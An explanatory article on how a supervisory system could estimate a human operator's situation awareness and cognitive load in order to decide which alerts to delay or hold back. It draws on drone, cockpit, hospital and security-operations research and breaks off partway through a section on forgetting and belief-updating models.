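# Estimating an operator's awareness and cognitive load to decide which alerts to hold back

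## Why would a system hold back alerts according to the operator's state?

People who supervise aircraft, drones, industrial plants, patients or computer networks rely on alerts, which are messages, sounds or other signals meant to get the operator's attention. A conventional system sends an alert whenever a reading crosses a threshold, whatever the operator is doing. Throttling means reducing the flow of less important alerts by delaying, grouping or dropping them, or by making them less conspicuous. A system that throttles according to the operator's state also uses estimates of what the operator already knows and how busy they are.

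Suppose one operator supervises four drones searching a river for a missing person. Drone 2 has detected a shape in the water, and the operator is studying its video to confirm or reject the sighting. At that moment, drone 3 reports that its battery has fallen to 30 percent. The system can show this notice at once or hold it.

The scene is based on Drone Response, a system for emergency missions with several drones that Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) describe in *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming*. Each drone's vision software gives a detected object a confidence score for its classification and a reliability score that accounts for image noise and for scenes unlike the training data. When reliability is low, the drone prompts the operator, who watches the video and chooses "confirm" or "reject". If the operator doesn't answer within a waiting period, the software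 logs the failure and the drone goes back to deciding autonomously. A badly timed battery notice can therefore take up the time the operator has to answer, leaving the drone to decide without their judgment.

Whether to hold the notice depends first on how critical it is. Suppose the battery loses two points a minute and the flight home uses ten points. At 30 percent, drone 3 can stay out for another ten minutes, and the battery loses little more than one point if the notice is held for the forty seconds the operator spends on the sighting. At 11 percent, the drone would have to turn back within half a minute, and the alert would be critical, meaning that it concerns a condition that will cause serious harm unless the operator acts soon. The decision also depends on whether she already knows about the battery. The notice adds almost nothing if she opened drone 3's battery panel a minute ago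 and read 32 percent, but it adds a good deal if she last saw it at 80. Finally, it depends on how busy she is, because the same notice interrupts very little once she has rejected the sighting and the other drones are flying straight legs.

Drone Response already deals with the first of these. Its rules mark some alerts as essential, which the display always shows, and rank the others from 1 to 5. A ranked alert appears only if it does not push the number of alerts on the display over a maximum. Neither the ranking nor the maximum depends on whether the operator has just looked at drone 3's battery. Cleland-Huang and colleagues suggest that the system could change the type and frequency of its alerts when her responses begin to lag, which would be a step towards using her state.

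### Awareness and load

Situation awareness, shortened here to awareness, is the usual name for what the operator knows. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) adopts the definition of human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. With drone 3, the operator perceives that the battery reads 30 percent, comprehends that this is enough for the current leg of the search but not the next, and projects that in ten minutes the drone will have to turn back, leaving the east bank unsearched. A bare battery notice supplies only the first level, so an operator who already knows the number may still need to be told that the east bank will go unsearched.

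Cognitive load, which some sources call mental workload, is how much of the operator's limited mental capacity the current work takes up. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) puts the limit of working memory at about four chunks when people cannot rehearse, a chunk being whatever the mind handles as one unit. By a rough count, the operator judging the sighting is already holding four: the shape, its distance from the bank, the position of the rescue boat, and the time left to answer.

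Awareness and cognitive load are separate parts of an operator's state. An operator whose drones have flown straight lines for forty minutes may have almost no load and have stopped looking at the screens. Wang and colleagues note that long routine monitoring makes people disengage, and that a rare hazard then places high demand on them at the moment they have to act. Another operator, who is bringing two drones round to a sighting, may be at the limit of their capacity and still know exactly where everything is.

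In their own experiment, eighteen students and research staff monitored a simulated ground vehicle and a simulated drone while other vehicles closed in, using screens, a vibrating vest or both. After each trial they filled in two questionnaires. On the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), they rated how demanding the situation was, how much attention they could supply and how well they understood it. On the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), they rated the work itself on six scales, including mental demand, time pressure and effort. The two measures changed together between vehicles, with lower awareness scores and higher workload for the drone than for the ground vehicle. But the vest, with or without the screens, raised awareness scores above those for screens alone and did not raise workload.

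Some of the coupling comes from the instrument. The usual overall SART score is

understanding − (demand − supply),

so a situation that feels more demanding lowers the score by arithmetic alone. In the drone condition, though, rated understanding fell as well, which the formula does not explain. The vest result needs a caution of its own. An earlier comparison that Wang and colleagues cite found SART closer to operators' confidence than to the accuracy of their knowledge, and the vest may partly have made people feel informed.

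Studies of people who supervise many drones also give mixed results. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents an interface for controlling drone fleets, cites earlier work in which larger fleets forced operators to divide their attention, which risked raising their workload and reducing their awareness. Yet *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), a study of pilots overseeing delivery drones, found no detectable increase in estimated workload as the number of active drones grew under normal conditions. Awareness was generally very good but fell in two tasks. One was a weather event, and briefings before the session had influenced that result. The number of drones is evidently a poor substitute for an estimate of the operator's workload or awareness.

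Deciding whether to hold back an alert is hardest when the operator is both unaware and overloaded, because she most needs the information when receiving it is most disruptive. The decision is easier if she already knows the information, since withholding the alert does little harm, or if she is idle, since she can take in the alert with little disruption.

### How many alerts, and how many matter

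Holding back alerts according to the operator's state is worthwhile only if there are many alerts. In hospitals, alerts are usually called alarms. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, counted 396,011 monitor alarms at three Swedish emergency departments in two months. At the two larger departments, one sounded every 30 seconds on average. About 85 percent were technical, meaning that the monitor could not read the patient's vital signs, for instance because an electrode had come loose. The researchers could not determine how many of the rest were false.

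According to the summary of earlier studies in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, fewer than 23 percent of intensive-care alarms are actionable. The international standard cited in the paper defines an alarm as actionable if staff should intervene within a set time to prevent or counteract a patient's deterioration.

Network security has a similar problem on a larger scale. Analysts in security operations centres review alerts from software that watches for attacks. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts, covering more than four years, from the centre that protects a supercomputing facility in Illinois. Between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts arrived each day, and 0.01 percent were connected to a successful attack. From 2020 an automatic router dealt with a subset of the alerts, so the nine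 people at the centre did not see them all.

The data end in 2022 and describe one unusually open network, but more recent counts from elsewhere are also high. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, recorded 15,060 alerts from one of several tools in a company's network during a week that included a simulated attack. At a large internet company, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SherAgent*, found that hundreds of high-priority alerts a day still needed manual investigation after automatic filtering, each taking 10 to 20 minutes. Even a hundred alerts at ten minutes each would take almost seventeen hours. Centres are hard to compare precisely because, as Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Hype to ROI*, no single standard governs which metrics they should keep.

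More accurate detectors can still produce mostly false alerts, because attacks are rare. On a network with a million events a day, ten of which belong to an attack, a detector that catches all ten and wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand sends analysts about 1,000 false alerts and 10 true ones. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, count this effect of rare attacks among the primary causes of alert fatigue.

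Improving accuracy would also prevent only some unneeded alerts. In the Illinois data, 49 percent of alerts were "benign triggers", which correctly matched a rule but had a legitimate explanation, such as an outdated version of Java that the organisation had decided to keep. Even a perfect detector of outdated Java would keep sending these alerts unless the system had some record that the operators already knew about the old version.

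Alarm fatigue, or alert fatigue, is a slower or missing response after exposure to many alerts that were false or needed no action. If the system does not hold back alerts, people filter them crudely themselves. Ndichu and colleagues give the examples of blanket suppression rules, skimming by severity and too much trust in the tools' own severity scores, all of which leave blind spots that an attacker can use.

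Switching off most alerts is not a solution either. In a second study of the Swedish departments, *Correlations between monitor alarm workload and overall workload in Swedish emergency departments*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2026) asked staff about the hour they had just worked. Staff called the monitors helpful in 68 percent of the assessments and disruptive in 18 percent. Their ratings of alarm workload and overall workload correlated at 0.53, which is consistent with alarms adding to load, but equally consistent with busy staff finding the same alarms harder to bear.

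### Why awareness has to be inferred

Questioning operators is a poor way for a system to learn what they know while they work. SART and NASA-TLX collect ratings after the trial, which suits a researcher comparing two displays but is too late for a system that has forty seconds to decide about a battery notice. With the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze the task partway through, ask the operator about the current situation, and check the answers against the facts. This measures knowledge more directly than a rating does, but nobody can freeze four drones in flight over a river. Asking would also spoil the measurement, because an operator who is asked for drone 3's battery level will look at it.

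An operator's responses to alerts are easy to record but hard to interpret. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia about the alerts in their electronic record systems. Some described clicking alerts away without taking in the content. Others recognised alerts from their title or layout and dismissed them just as fast, but did not feel fatigued; a few of these alerts had been useful as quick prompts. One doctor dismissed reminders to update a patient's resuscitation plan because they appeared when the doctor had opened the chart for something else. A log would record all of these as fast dismissals. Newton and colleagues conclude that observable behaviour cannot fully capture a mental state and that researchers should also collect clinicians' own reports, though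 a system in live operation can rarely collect them.

Critics of the concept of awareness have described a related circular argument, in which researchers infer that an operator lost awareness because she responded badly, then explain the bad response by the loss of awareness. An estimate used to guide alerts needs evidence from before the response, such as what was on the screen, what the operator opened and how long ago. Much of this is telemetry, data that the machine already records about its own state and surroundings. Cognitive load is also hard to estimate, because the most accurate laboratory methods depend on sensors worn on the body or pointed at the eyes.

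### The loop

A system that holds back alerts according to the operator's state therefore works in a cycle, much like the standard design for self-adapting software that Cleland-Huang and colleagues start from. Software built this way monitors, analyses, plans and executes, using a shared store of knowledge. For the battery notice, the cycle would run as follows.

1. Record events. The software logs drone 3's charge, the last time the operator opened its panel and the moment drone 2 asked for her judgment.
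2. Estimate awareness and load. She last saw the charge at 80 percent, so she probably does not know that it is at 30. The open request and the running clock suggest that she is busy.
3. Decide. The drone has ten minutes in hand, so the notice can wait. Had the alert been critical, the system would have sent it without consulting either estimate.
4. Deliver. When she confirms or rejects the sighting, the notice appears beside drone 3 on the map.
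5. Observe the response. If she opens the panel or calls the drone home, the system raises its estimate of what she knows. If she does neither, it cannot tell whether she missed the notice or read it and chose to wait, and it has to leave both possibilities open when the cycle begins again.

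## How can a system estimate what the operator knows?

A supervisory system already stores the current value of everything it monitors, such as each drone's charge, position and speed. The basic way to estimate the operator's awareness is to keep a second copy that holds the value she last took in for each item, as far as the system can tell. Where the two copies differ, she probably doesn't know the current value. For example, if drone 3's charge falls from 80 percent to 30 while she is watching drone 2, the first copy changes to 30 but the second stays at 80.

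Comparing the two copies is easy, but deciding when to update the second is hard because the system never directly observes the operator taking anything in. It has a record of what it displayed, where she looked, what she acknowledged and what she did, and some of these are much stronger evidence of what she knows than others.

Displaying a value is the weakest evidence that the operator knows it, since it shows only that she could have seen it. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled 25 flight-simulator studies in which something unexpected happened, such as another aircraft straying onto the runway or a warning light coming on. Pilots missed 32 percent of the events on average. An operator would probably miss fewer of the changes she expects, but a system that treated every displayed value as known would still often be wrong.

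Where the operator looks is better evidence of what she knows. An eye tracker can record a look, or the software can infer one more crudely from a click. Opening drone 3's battery panel suggests that she wanted something from it, possibly the temperature.

Acknowledging an alert is often no stronger evidence that the operator knows what it says than looking at it. When the Australian doctors dismissed alerts at once, their click was the same whether or not they had taken in the content.

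An operator's actions are the strongest evidence that she knows something when they would make sense only if she knew it. If she calls drone 3 home just as its charge reaches 30 percent, she has very likely seen the charge. If she calls all four drones home because a storm is coming, the recall is no evidence that she has seen it. Doing nothing is weak evidence of whether she knows.

Many supervisory systems have nowhere to record what the operator knows. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) presents a general model of what designers should specify for missions like the river search. The model covers the drones' roles, the decisions they make alone, the permissions that limit those decisions, and a shared knowledge base. Agrawal and colleagues state that it does not represent humans explicitly. It includes the operator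 only when she supplies information, changes a permission or issues a command. She can use the knowledge base to build her awareness, but the model has no place to record which parts she has used.

A second copy would need a new kind of entry that records the operator, the item, the value she last took in, the time and the evidence. The model's existing parts could supply some of that evidence. In one of its scenarios, firefighters notice smoke at one end of a building and enter it in the knowledge base so that the drones change their plan. The firefighters who reported the smoke already know about it, so they would not need an alert about it.

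### From a gap to a number

A 50-foot gap in altitude can't be compared directly with a 50-point gap in battery charge, so the system needs a common scale. Schwerd and Schulte, in *Situation Awareness Adaptive Alerting in an Aircraft Cockpit*, built one for pilots in a fast-jet simulator. Cameras tracked each pilot's eyes 60 times a second. Whenever the pilot's gaze settled on an instrument, the software stored the displayed value as the one the pilot knew.

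Eye-tracking researchers more often use averages, such as how frequently a pilot looks at each instrument. Schwerd and Schulte rejected these because a pilot can scan well for most of a flight and still miss the one change that matters within a few seconds. Averages of gaze also leave out what the aircraft is doing. Their own measure, awareness deviation, combines the two:

awareness deviation = 1 − exp(−|d| / c)

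Here d is the gap between the current value and the last-seen value, and c is a gap that matters for the task. If c is 30 knots, the deviation is 0.28 when the pilot's last-seen speed is off by 10 knots, 0.63 when it is off by 30, and 0.86 when it is off by 60. The curve flattens because a pilot whose last-seen speed is off by 60 knots is already badly wrong, and another 60 would add only 0.12.

For text, switches and modes, which have no numerical gap, d is 0 if the two copies match and 1 if they differ. For positions, d is the distance over the ground.

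The system gives a spoken keyword alert, such as "altitude", when the deviation stays above 0.6 for a set delay. In the formula, a deviation of 0.6 corresponds to a gap of about 0.92 times c, which gives the following limits for the experiment's settings.

| Item | c | Gap that passes 0.6 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 200 feet | 183 feet | 2 seconds |
| Speed | 30 knots | 27 knots | 2 seconds |
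| Position on route | 3,000 metres | 2,750 metres | 3 seconds |
| New warning | 1 | any unseen warning | 5 seconds |
| New message | 1 | any unseen message | 5 seconds |

The delay gives the pilot a chance to notice unaided. When the pilot looks at the instrument, the system resets the deviation to zero and cancels the countdown. If an alert sounds and the pilot still doesn't look, the countdown starts again and the alert repeats.

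Schwerd and Schulte used the deviation to add alerts, but a system could also use it to hold them back. Suppose c is 20 points of battery charge. If the operator last saw drone 3 at 32 percent and it is now at 30, the deviation is 0.10 and the notice can wait. If she last saw it at 80, the deviation is 0.92.

The formula stops counting a change once the value returns to where it was. If an aircraft's speed climbs from 300 knots to 340 and falls back to 300 while the pilot is looking elsewhere, the deviation returns to zero even though the pilot missed the whole episode. This hardly matters for a battery, since charge doesn't recover in flight, but if a patient's heart rhythm goes wrong for a minute and then corrects itself, the missed episode may be the important information. The formula also has no term for time, so an unchanged value that the operator saw an hour ago counts as fully known.

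It also treats the pilot's knowledge as unchanged since the last look, although people extrapolate. Some participants triggered route alerts while they were flying the route correctly, and Schwerd and Schulte concluded that predictable changes should have a longer delay because the pilot probably knows about them. Another remedy would be to update the second copy by extrapolation. If the operator saw 40 percent five minutes ago and the drone loses two points a minute, her entry could now be 30. This assumes she has worked out the change herself, which is less likely if she has spent the five minutes on something else.

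The experiment checked the measure by comparing deviation with flying errors in a half-hour trial without alerts. Across ten pilots, average deviation correlated with average error at 0.88 for altitude, 0.75 for speed and 0.65 for the route. These correlations are high, but the sample is very small and part of the relationship comes from the set-up. Simulated gusts pushed the aircraft off its target, and until the pilot looked at the instrument, the same gust raised both the deviation and the error. The correlations are good evidence that the measure identifies pilots who neglect an instrument, but much weaker evidence that a pilot with a low deviation could have reported the altitude.

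### Predicting what the operator will notice

Few control rooms have eye trackers. Without one, a system can fall back on a model of where people tend to look. One widely used model is SEEV, named after salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, added it to MIDAS, a NASA program that simulates people working with machines. For each area the operator might look at, the model computes

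P = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

The capital letters describe the display, and the lowercase letters are weights. P is meant as the probability of attending to the area, but a weighted sum can fall outside the range 0 to 1, so it is safer to treat P as a relative score.

Salience (S) is how much an event stands out. The analyst rates it from 1 (a change with no increase in brightness) to 4 (repeated flashing). Effort (EF) is the only term that makes a look less likely. The software computes it as the angle between the current point of gaze and the area, divided by 90 degrees, with a maximum of 1. Expectancy (EX) is how often the operator expects something new in that area. An altimeter in a steady descent scores low because its reading changes at a constant rate.

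Value (V) depends on the current tasks. In an example from Gore and colleagues, avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8, and holding speed and heading has an importance of 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, so its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50. The main flight display has a relevance of 0 to the first task and 0.4 to the second, so its value is 0.08. The simulated pilot therefore spends far more time looking out of the window.

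SEEV would predict that an operator studying a shape in the river won't look at drone 3's battery icon, because every term counts against it: the icon is dim, sits across the screen from the video, seldom does anything surprising, and has little to do with the sighting. But the prediction depends on ratings that an analyst enters by hand. A live system would need to derive them itself. This is feasible for effort and expectancy, since the software can track where each icon is and how often it changes, but much harder for value.

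N-SEEV (the N stands for "noticing") adds a particular event to the scene and predicts how long a simulated eye takes to reach it. Wickens and colleagues set the eye to make two fixations a second and counted the event as missed if none landed on it within 7.5 seconds, or 15 fixations. If each fixation had an independent 5 percent chance of landing on the event, the chance of a miss would be 0.95 to the power of 15, or 46 percent. At 10 percent per fixation, it would be 21 percent. But in N-SEEV each fixation depends on where the eye already is, so the researchers ran the model 1,000 times for each condition and counted the misses.

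They then compared its predictions with the miss rates from the pooled simulator studies in six conditions. Two of these conditions compared pilots with and without a "highway in the sky", a cockpit display that draws the flight path as a track to follow. Pilots using it missed 55 percent of truly surprising events outside the window, while pilots without it missed 33 percent. Predicted and observed rates correlated at 0.73. All six predictions were within 14 percentage points of the observed rates, and four were within 7.

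This is a respectable result for a model whose main settings came from other data. But the test covered only six conditions, and the 7.5-second limit was not fully independent of it. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that they had no firm basis for the limit, except that it best fit an earlier experiment and gave the best correlation with these same miss rates.

In a system that holds back alerts, N-SEEV would be most useful where the evidence of what the operator knows is weakest. If the model estimated a 40 percent chance that she had noticed the battery icon, the system could record a 40 percent chance that she knows what it shows. It wouldn't have to assume either that she knows because the icon was displayed or that she doesn't because no look was recorded.

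MIDAS also produces a summary score for awareness. *Modeling Pilot Situation Awareness* (Hooey, Gore and colleagues, 2010) lists the information relevant to a task and gives each required piece a weight of 2 and each desirable piece a weight of 1. Each piece scores 0 if the simulated operator has not detected it, 0.5 if they have detected it and 1 if they have comprehended it. Awareness is the weighted total divided by the highest possible total. Suppose that an operator bringing drone 3 home must know its charge and position, and that knowing the wind speed is desirable. An operator who has comprehended the charge, detected the position and missed the wind speed scores (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 5, or 0.6.

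In this model, "comprehended" means only that the simulated eye stayed on the display long enough to read it. Hooey and colleagues say that the model covers only perception, the first of Endsley's levels. They tested it on a simulated crew approaching Dallas/Fort Worth airport. A captain with a head-up display, which superimposes instruments on the view ahead, scored higher on awareness for flying the aircraft. A first officer with an advanced three-dimensional navigation display scored higher on awareness for navigation. The researchers expected both results, which confirm that the program responds to cockpit design. As of 2010, they had not yet compared its output with real pilots.

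This kind of ratio is useful for a designer choosing between two cockpits. It is less useful for deciding whether to hold back a single alert, because an operator can score 0.8 on the whole task and still be unaware of the item the alert concerns. The scores for separate items, before MIDAS adds them up, are more useful for that decision.

### Combining uncertain evidence

Most of the evidence described so far is probabilistic, and Bayesian networks are a standard way to combine it. Each network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with tables showing how the probabilities of each variable depend on the variables that point to it. When new evidence arrives, the software updates the probabilities of everything connected to it.

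Suppose the system puts the chance that the operator knows about drone 3's charge at 0.5. Suppose also that operators who know a drone is down to 30 percent call it home or shorten its route within a minute 60 percent of the time, and that operators who don't know do so 10 percent of the time, for other reasons. If she calls it home, the chance that she knew rises to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.86.

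If the minute passes and she does nothing, it falls to

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.31.

Her inaction makes it less likely that she noticed, but doesn't rule it out. A dynamic Bayesian network repeats this update at each time step, starting from the previous result. Its weakness is that it relies on tables of probabilities, which a real system would have to get from records or experts. The 60 and 10 percent used here are invented.

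*A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses a Bayesian network to estimate operators' awareness in nuclear control rooms. The researchers identified eleven factors that affect awareness, including training, teamwork, interface quality, available time and stress, from 212 reports of events at Chinese plants between 2007 and 2021. Experts rated the factors in each report from 1 to 5, and further expert judgments supplied the network's probabilities. Two factors, stress and attention, change during a task, and the network updates them from the operator's skin conductance and pupil size.

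The researchers tested the network on 41 people, 33 of them licensed operators, who worked in small teams through a simulated steam-generator leak. Its estimate of the probability that awareness was adequate fell from 0.778 to 0.762 over the scenario, and differed by about 2 percent from scores based on SAGAT's freeze-and-ask questions. This agreement is weak evidence that the network is accurate, because the listed SAGAT scores range only from 0.778 to 0.791, and a constant guess of 0.78 would have been closer than the network at every point. The researchers also describe two pauses for SAGAT questions but list scores at four points in the scenario, so it is unclear what data they used for the comparison.

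A separate neural network in the framework predicts operators' SART scores from the eleven factors. Its mean error was 13.8 percent for overall awareness. Operators fill in SART themselves, so the network is predicting a self-rating, and some of its inputs, such as stress and attention, are closely related to what SART asks about. A good prediction shows that people consistently report lower awareness in stressful, complex situations. An operator who feels well informed but has misread the pressure in the damaged generator would give a high rating, and a perfect prediction would reproduce that mistaken rating.

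The percentage is also hard to interpret alone, because ratings that cluster together are easy to predict within a few percent. The basic version of the neural network explained 83 percent of the variation in scores, with an error of 14.3 percent. An expanded version cut the error to 9.5 percent but explained only 62 percent of the variation.

A more basic problem with using Chen and colleagues' framework to hold back alerts is that it estimates only how aware an operator is in general. A low estimate could justify more caution with all alerts, but it doesn't show whether she knows about a particular reading.

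### Reading awareness from gaze and the body

Two laboratory studies from 2025 tried to predict awareness from signals people give off while they work, and both checked the predictions against questions with right answers.

Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, fitted 31 people with six sets of sensors, which recorded heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, eye movements, electrical activity in the brain (EEG) and blood oxygen near the brain's surface. (This Endsley is Tristan, not Mica.) Participants spent 24 minutes on a simulated piloting task with four parts: watching dials, tracking a target, changing radio frequencies and balancing fuel tanks. The researchers stopped the task twelve times, blanked the displays and asked 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each of Mica Endsley's levels. For example, they might ask whether a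 pump was on, whether a tank's level was rising and whether the tank would pass its limit within 30 seconds.

Q² measures accuracy by comparing a model's errors on held-out data with the errors from always guessing the average. A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than guessing the average scores 0. Models that used all the sensors at once reached 0.14 for perception, 0.00 for comprehension, 0.26 for projection and 0.36 for the total. A Q² of 0.36 means the typical error is about 20 percent smaller than guessing the average would give. Building a separate model for each sensor and combining their predictions raised Q² for the total to 0.41, and using only EEG and eye tracking raised it to 0.48. Models trained on shuffled scores did worse than guessing the average, so the signals carry some information.

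These figures don't measure accuracy on new people. Smith and colleagues held out a fifth of the data at a time, and every participant appeared in every fifth, so each model was trained on other trials from the person whose scores it was predicting. The scores were also running averages over three trials, so a held-out score shared trials with neighbouring scores that were probably in the training data. This overlap may inflate the results further. The researchers say the predictions may not yet be useful for intervening in real operations.

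In *Will You Be Aware?*, Qu, Hu and colleagues (2025) did test on new people. Their participants gave chest compressions to a mannequin while an augmented-reality headset displayed compression depth and rate over it. After 30 to 40 seconds, the mannequin began to bleed or vomit. The researchers watched what each participant did, then dimmed the display and asked what had happened and what the participant planned to do. They used the answers and behaviour to label awareness in each trial as good or poor. After exclusions, they had 30 people and 60 trials, 24 of which were labelled poor.

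The model used seven-second stretches of eye movement recorded before the incident. It treated each fixation as a point in a network, linked to the fixations that came next in time or lay close by. Trained on some participants and tested on others, it labelled 83.0 percent of the stretches correctly. Always answering "good" would have scored 58 percent, and logistic regression, a much simpler method, scored 76.4 percent. Each test group contained 180 stretches, but these overlapped heavily and came from just twelve trials by six people.

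People with good awareness made longer and faster eye movements and spent a smaller share of their time looking at the virtual display. The model used only data from before the bleeding or vomiting began, so it detected a way of looking around that makes noticing likely, not knowledge of the event itself. A control room with eye trackers could use that pattern in place of a simulated gaze. If an operator has been looking only at one video for some time, there is good reason to doubt that she has noticed a silent change elsewhere.

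### Does looking mean knowing?

Awareness deviation relies on the eye-mind hypothesis, which holds that people take in what their eyes are fixed on. Schwerd and Schulte treat a value as known once the pilot's gaze settles on it and as unknown until then. N-SEEV similarly counts an event as missed if no fixation lands on it in time.

People sometimes look straight at something and fail to register it. Schwerd and Schulte name this "look-but-failed-to-see" problem as a limit of their method, though their experiment did not measure how often it happened. It may also have occurred in the pooled flight studies, where pilots with a head-up display missed 36 percent of unexpected events outside the window, compared with 27 percent for pilots without one. The display superimposes the instruments on the outside view, so it should leave the pilot facing the right way. This evidence is suggestive at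 most, because miss rates do not show where the pilots were looking.

An operator can also register something without understanding it. In 5 of the 60 trials that Qu and colleagues analysed, participants perceived the incident correctly but were still labelled "poor" because they misunderstood it, made an unreasonable decision or did not do what they said they would. One participant saw the blood but carried on with compressions, and said afterwards that they did not know what had happened. A gaze-based second copy would have marked the blood as known.

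The opposite error arises when people know things they have not looked at. Qu and colleagues noticed that some taller participants stayed aware while barely moving their eyes, and suggest that they may have had a wider peripheral view. Peripheral vision is poor for reading digits, but an operator may still use it to notice that an icon has turned red. She may also hear about a change from a colleague, or hear a motor change, and an eye tracker will record neither. But people can misunderstand what they hear. In the compression study, only one of 36 people tried to locate a virtual ambulance with a siren. Most thought the siren meant the trial was over, and the researchers dropped that part from the analysis.

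Eye trackers also introduce errors. The one in the cockpit experiment was accurate to about one degree on average, or a little over a centimetre at a viewing distance of 70 centimetres. Schwerd and Schulte placed their instruments far apart, but they point out that real cockpits put indicators close together or combine several in one symbol. If a map shows drone 3's charge beside its altitude, a tracker with this accuracy may not be precise enough to tell which one the operator read.

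These errors are not equally serious. If the system doesn't detect that the operator noticed something from the corner of her eye, she gets an alert she didn't need. But if it assumes she took in something that she looked at without registering, it may hold back an alert she did need. A cautious design would therefore require more than a passing glance before updating the second copy. MIDAS already works this way in simulation. It changes a display from "detected" to "comprehended" only after the eye has stayed on it long enough, and hard-to-read displays take longer. When the consequences are serious, the system could wait until the operator acts in a way that fits the new value.

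### Is awareness a measurable state?

Some critics think it is a mistake to try to estimate an operator's awareness, because "awareness" is a label that observers attach to good performance after the fact and nothing in the operator's head corresponds to it. If they are right, no estimate of awareness can be accurate or inaccurate. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, class awareness with workload, trust and boredom as hidden states that are hard to define precisely and to measure directly. They acknowledge its "controversial status" but say that such states have proved useful in engineering models.

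Usefulness alone doesn't answer the objection, since a vague label can be useful too. Mica Endsley answers it more directly by treating awareness as a state of knowledge, separate from the decisions and performance that follow. She devised SAGAT to measure that knowledge against the facts. An operator can know a tank's level and still make a bad decision, or not know it and make a good one by luck, so measuring awareness need not mean judging performance.

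This seems right for simple facts, although the measurements are noisy. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, participants averaged 4.87 correct answers out of six at each level, while guessing on every yes-or-no question would average 3. If participants guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew between three and four of the six answers on average. Self-ratings are a poor substitute, since Qu and colleagues found that SART scores correlated at only 0.26 with the researchers' own labels of good and poor awareness.

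A freeze test can also underrate a competent operator. Someone who checks the battery panel whenever she needs to know the charge may not remember the number, so she will seem unaware when the screen is blank. This objection is stronger for tests of comprehension and projection, where the right answer may depend on her goals, and strongest when a single score is meant to summarize everything she knows.

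To hold back a battery notice, a system needs to establish only that the operator could say roughly what drone 3's charge is. Researchers can test that regardless of what they conclude about awareness as a whole. They could stop a simulated mission, ask the operator for the charge of each drone, and count how often she is wrong about an item that the second copy marks as known. Schwerd and Schulte compared awareness deviation with flying errors instead, so their experiment does not show how often a pilot with a low deviation has still missed something.

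## How do elapsed time and earlier alerts lower awareness?

Elapsed time can lower awareness through forgetting, where the operator no longer remembers a figure she read, or staleness, where she remembers a figure that is no longer true. Suppose she read drone 3's charge ten minutes ago, when it was 50 percent, and it is now 30. If a colleague asks her for the charge, she may have forgotten what she read, or she may remember it and answer "50".

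Staleness and forgetting both get worse with time, so a system that records only when the operator last looked at an item can't tell them apart. How fast the information goes stale depends on the item, while how fast she forgets it depends on her and what she has done since. She can forget a drone's assigned search sector even if it stays the same all day, and a wind reading she remembers well may be out of date within seconds. Staleness is also harder for her to notice. If she has forgotten a drone's battery charge, she probably knows that she has and can open the panel, but if she clearly remembers a reading of 50, she has little reason to check it.

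Schwerd and Schulte's awareness deviation is the scaled gap between the current value and the value the operator last saw. It has no term for time, so it measures only staleness. With c set at 20 points, the fall from 50 to 30 gives a deviation of 0.63.

A system doesn't need a theory of memory to detect staleness, because it has both values and can subtract one from the other. It does need one to estimate forgetting. A simple way to combine the two is

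estimated awareness = R × (1 − D)

where R is the chance that she still remembers the last-seen value and D is the awareness deviation. If she saw 32 percent a minute ago, the charge is now 30 and R is 0.5, the estimate is 0.45. If she saw 50 and certainly remembers it, the estimate is 0.37. These are similar scores, but the operator who remembers 50 is more likely to act on a wrong figure.

### A model with two half-lives

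The fraction of newly acquired information that a person still remembers after a given time is called the forgetting curve. Modellers have traditionally treated it as exponential decay, as *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) notes. Under exponential decay the same proportion disappears in every equal stretch of time, so one number, the half-life h, describes the whole curve:

awareness after t seconds = starting awareness × 0.5^(t/h)

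*A Computational Model of Attention/Situation Awareness* (McCarley, Wickens, Goh and Horrey, 2002) uses this curve in a simulation of how a pilot's awareness rises and falls as events arrive. Each event has an attention weight, which is higher if it is conspicuous or matters to the task. When events coincide, the simulated pilot divides attention between them in proportion to their weights. If a battery notice with a weight of 1 arrives at the same time as a radio call with a weight of 3, the notice gets a quarter of the attention.

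What the pilot attends to then changes awareness, which runs from 0 to 1. This part of the model is a form of belief updating, in which new evidence moves an existing belief part of the way instead of replacing it. Relevant, correct information raises awareness and misleading information lowers it. A simple rule of this kind for correct information is

new awareness = old awareness + s × v × (1 − old awareness)

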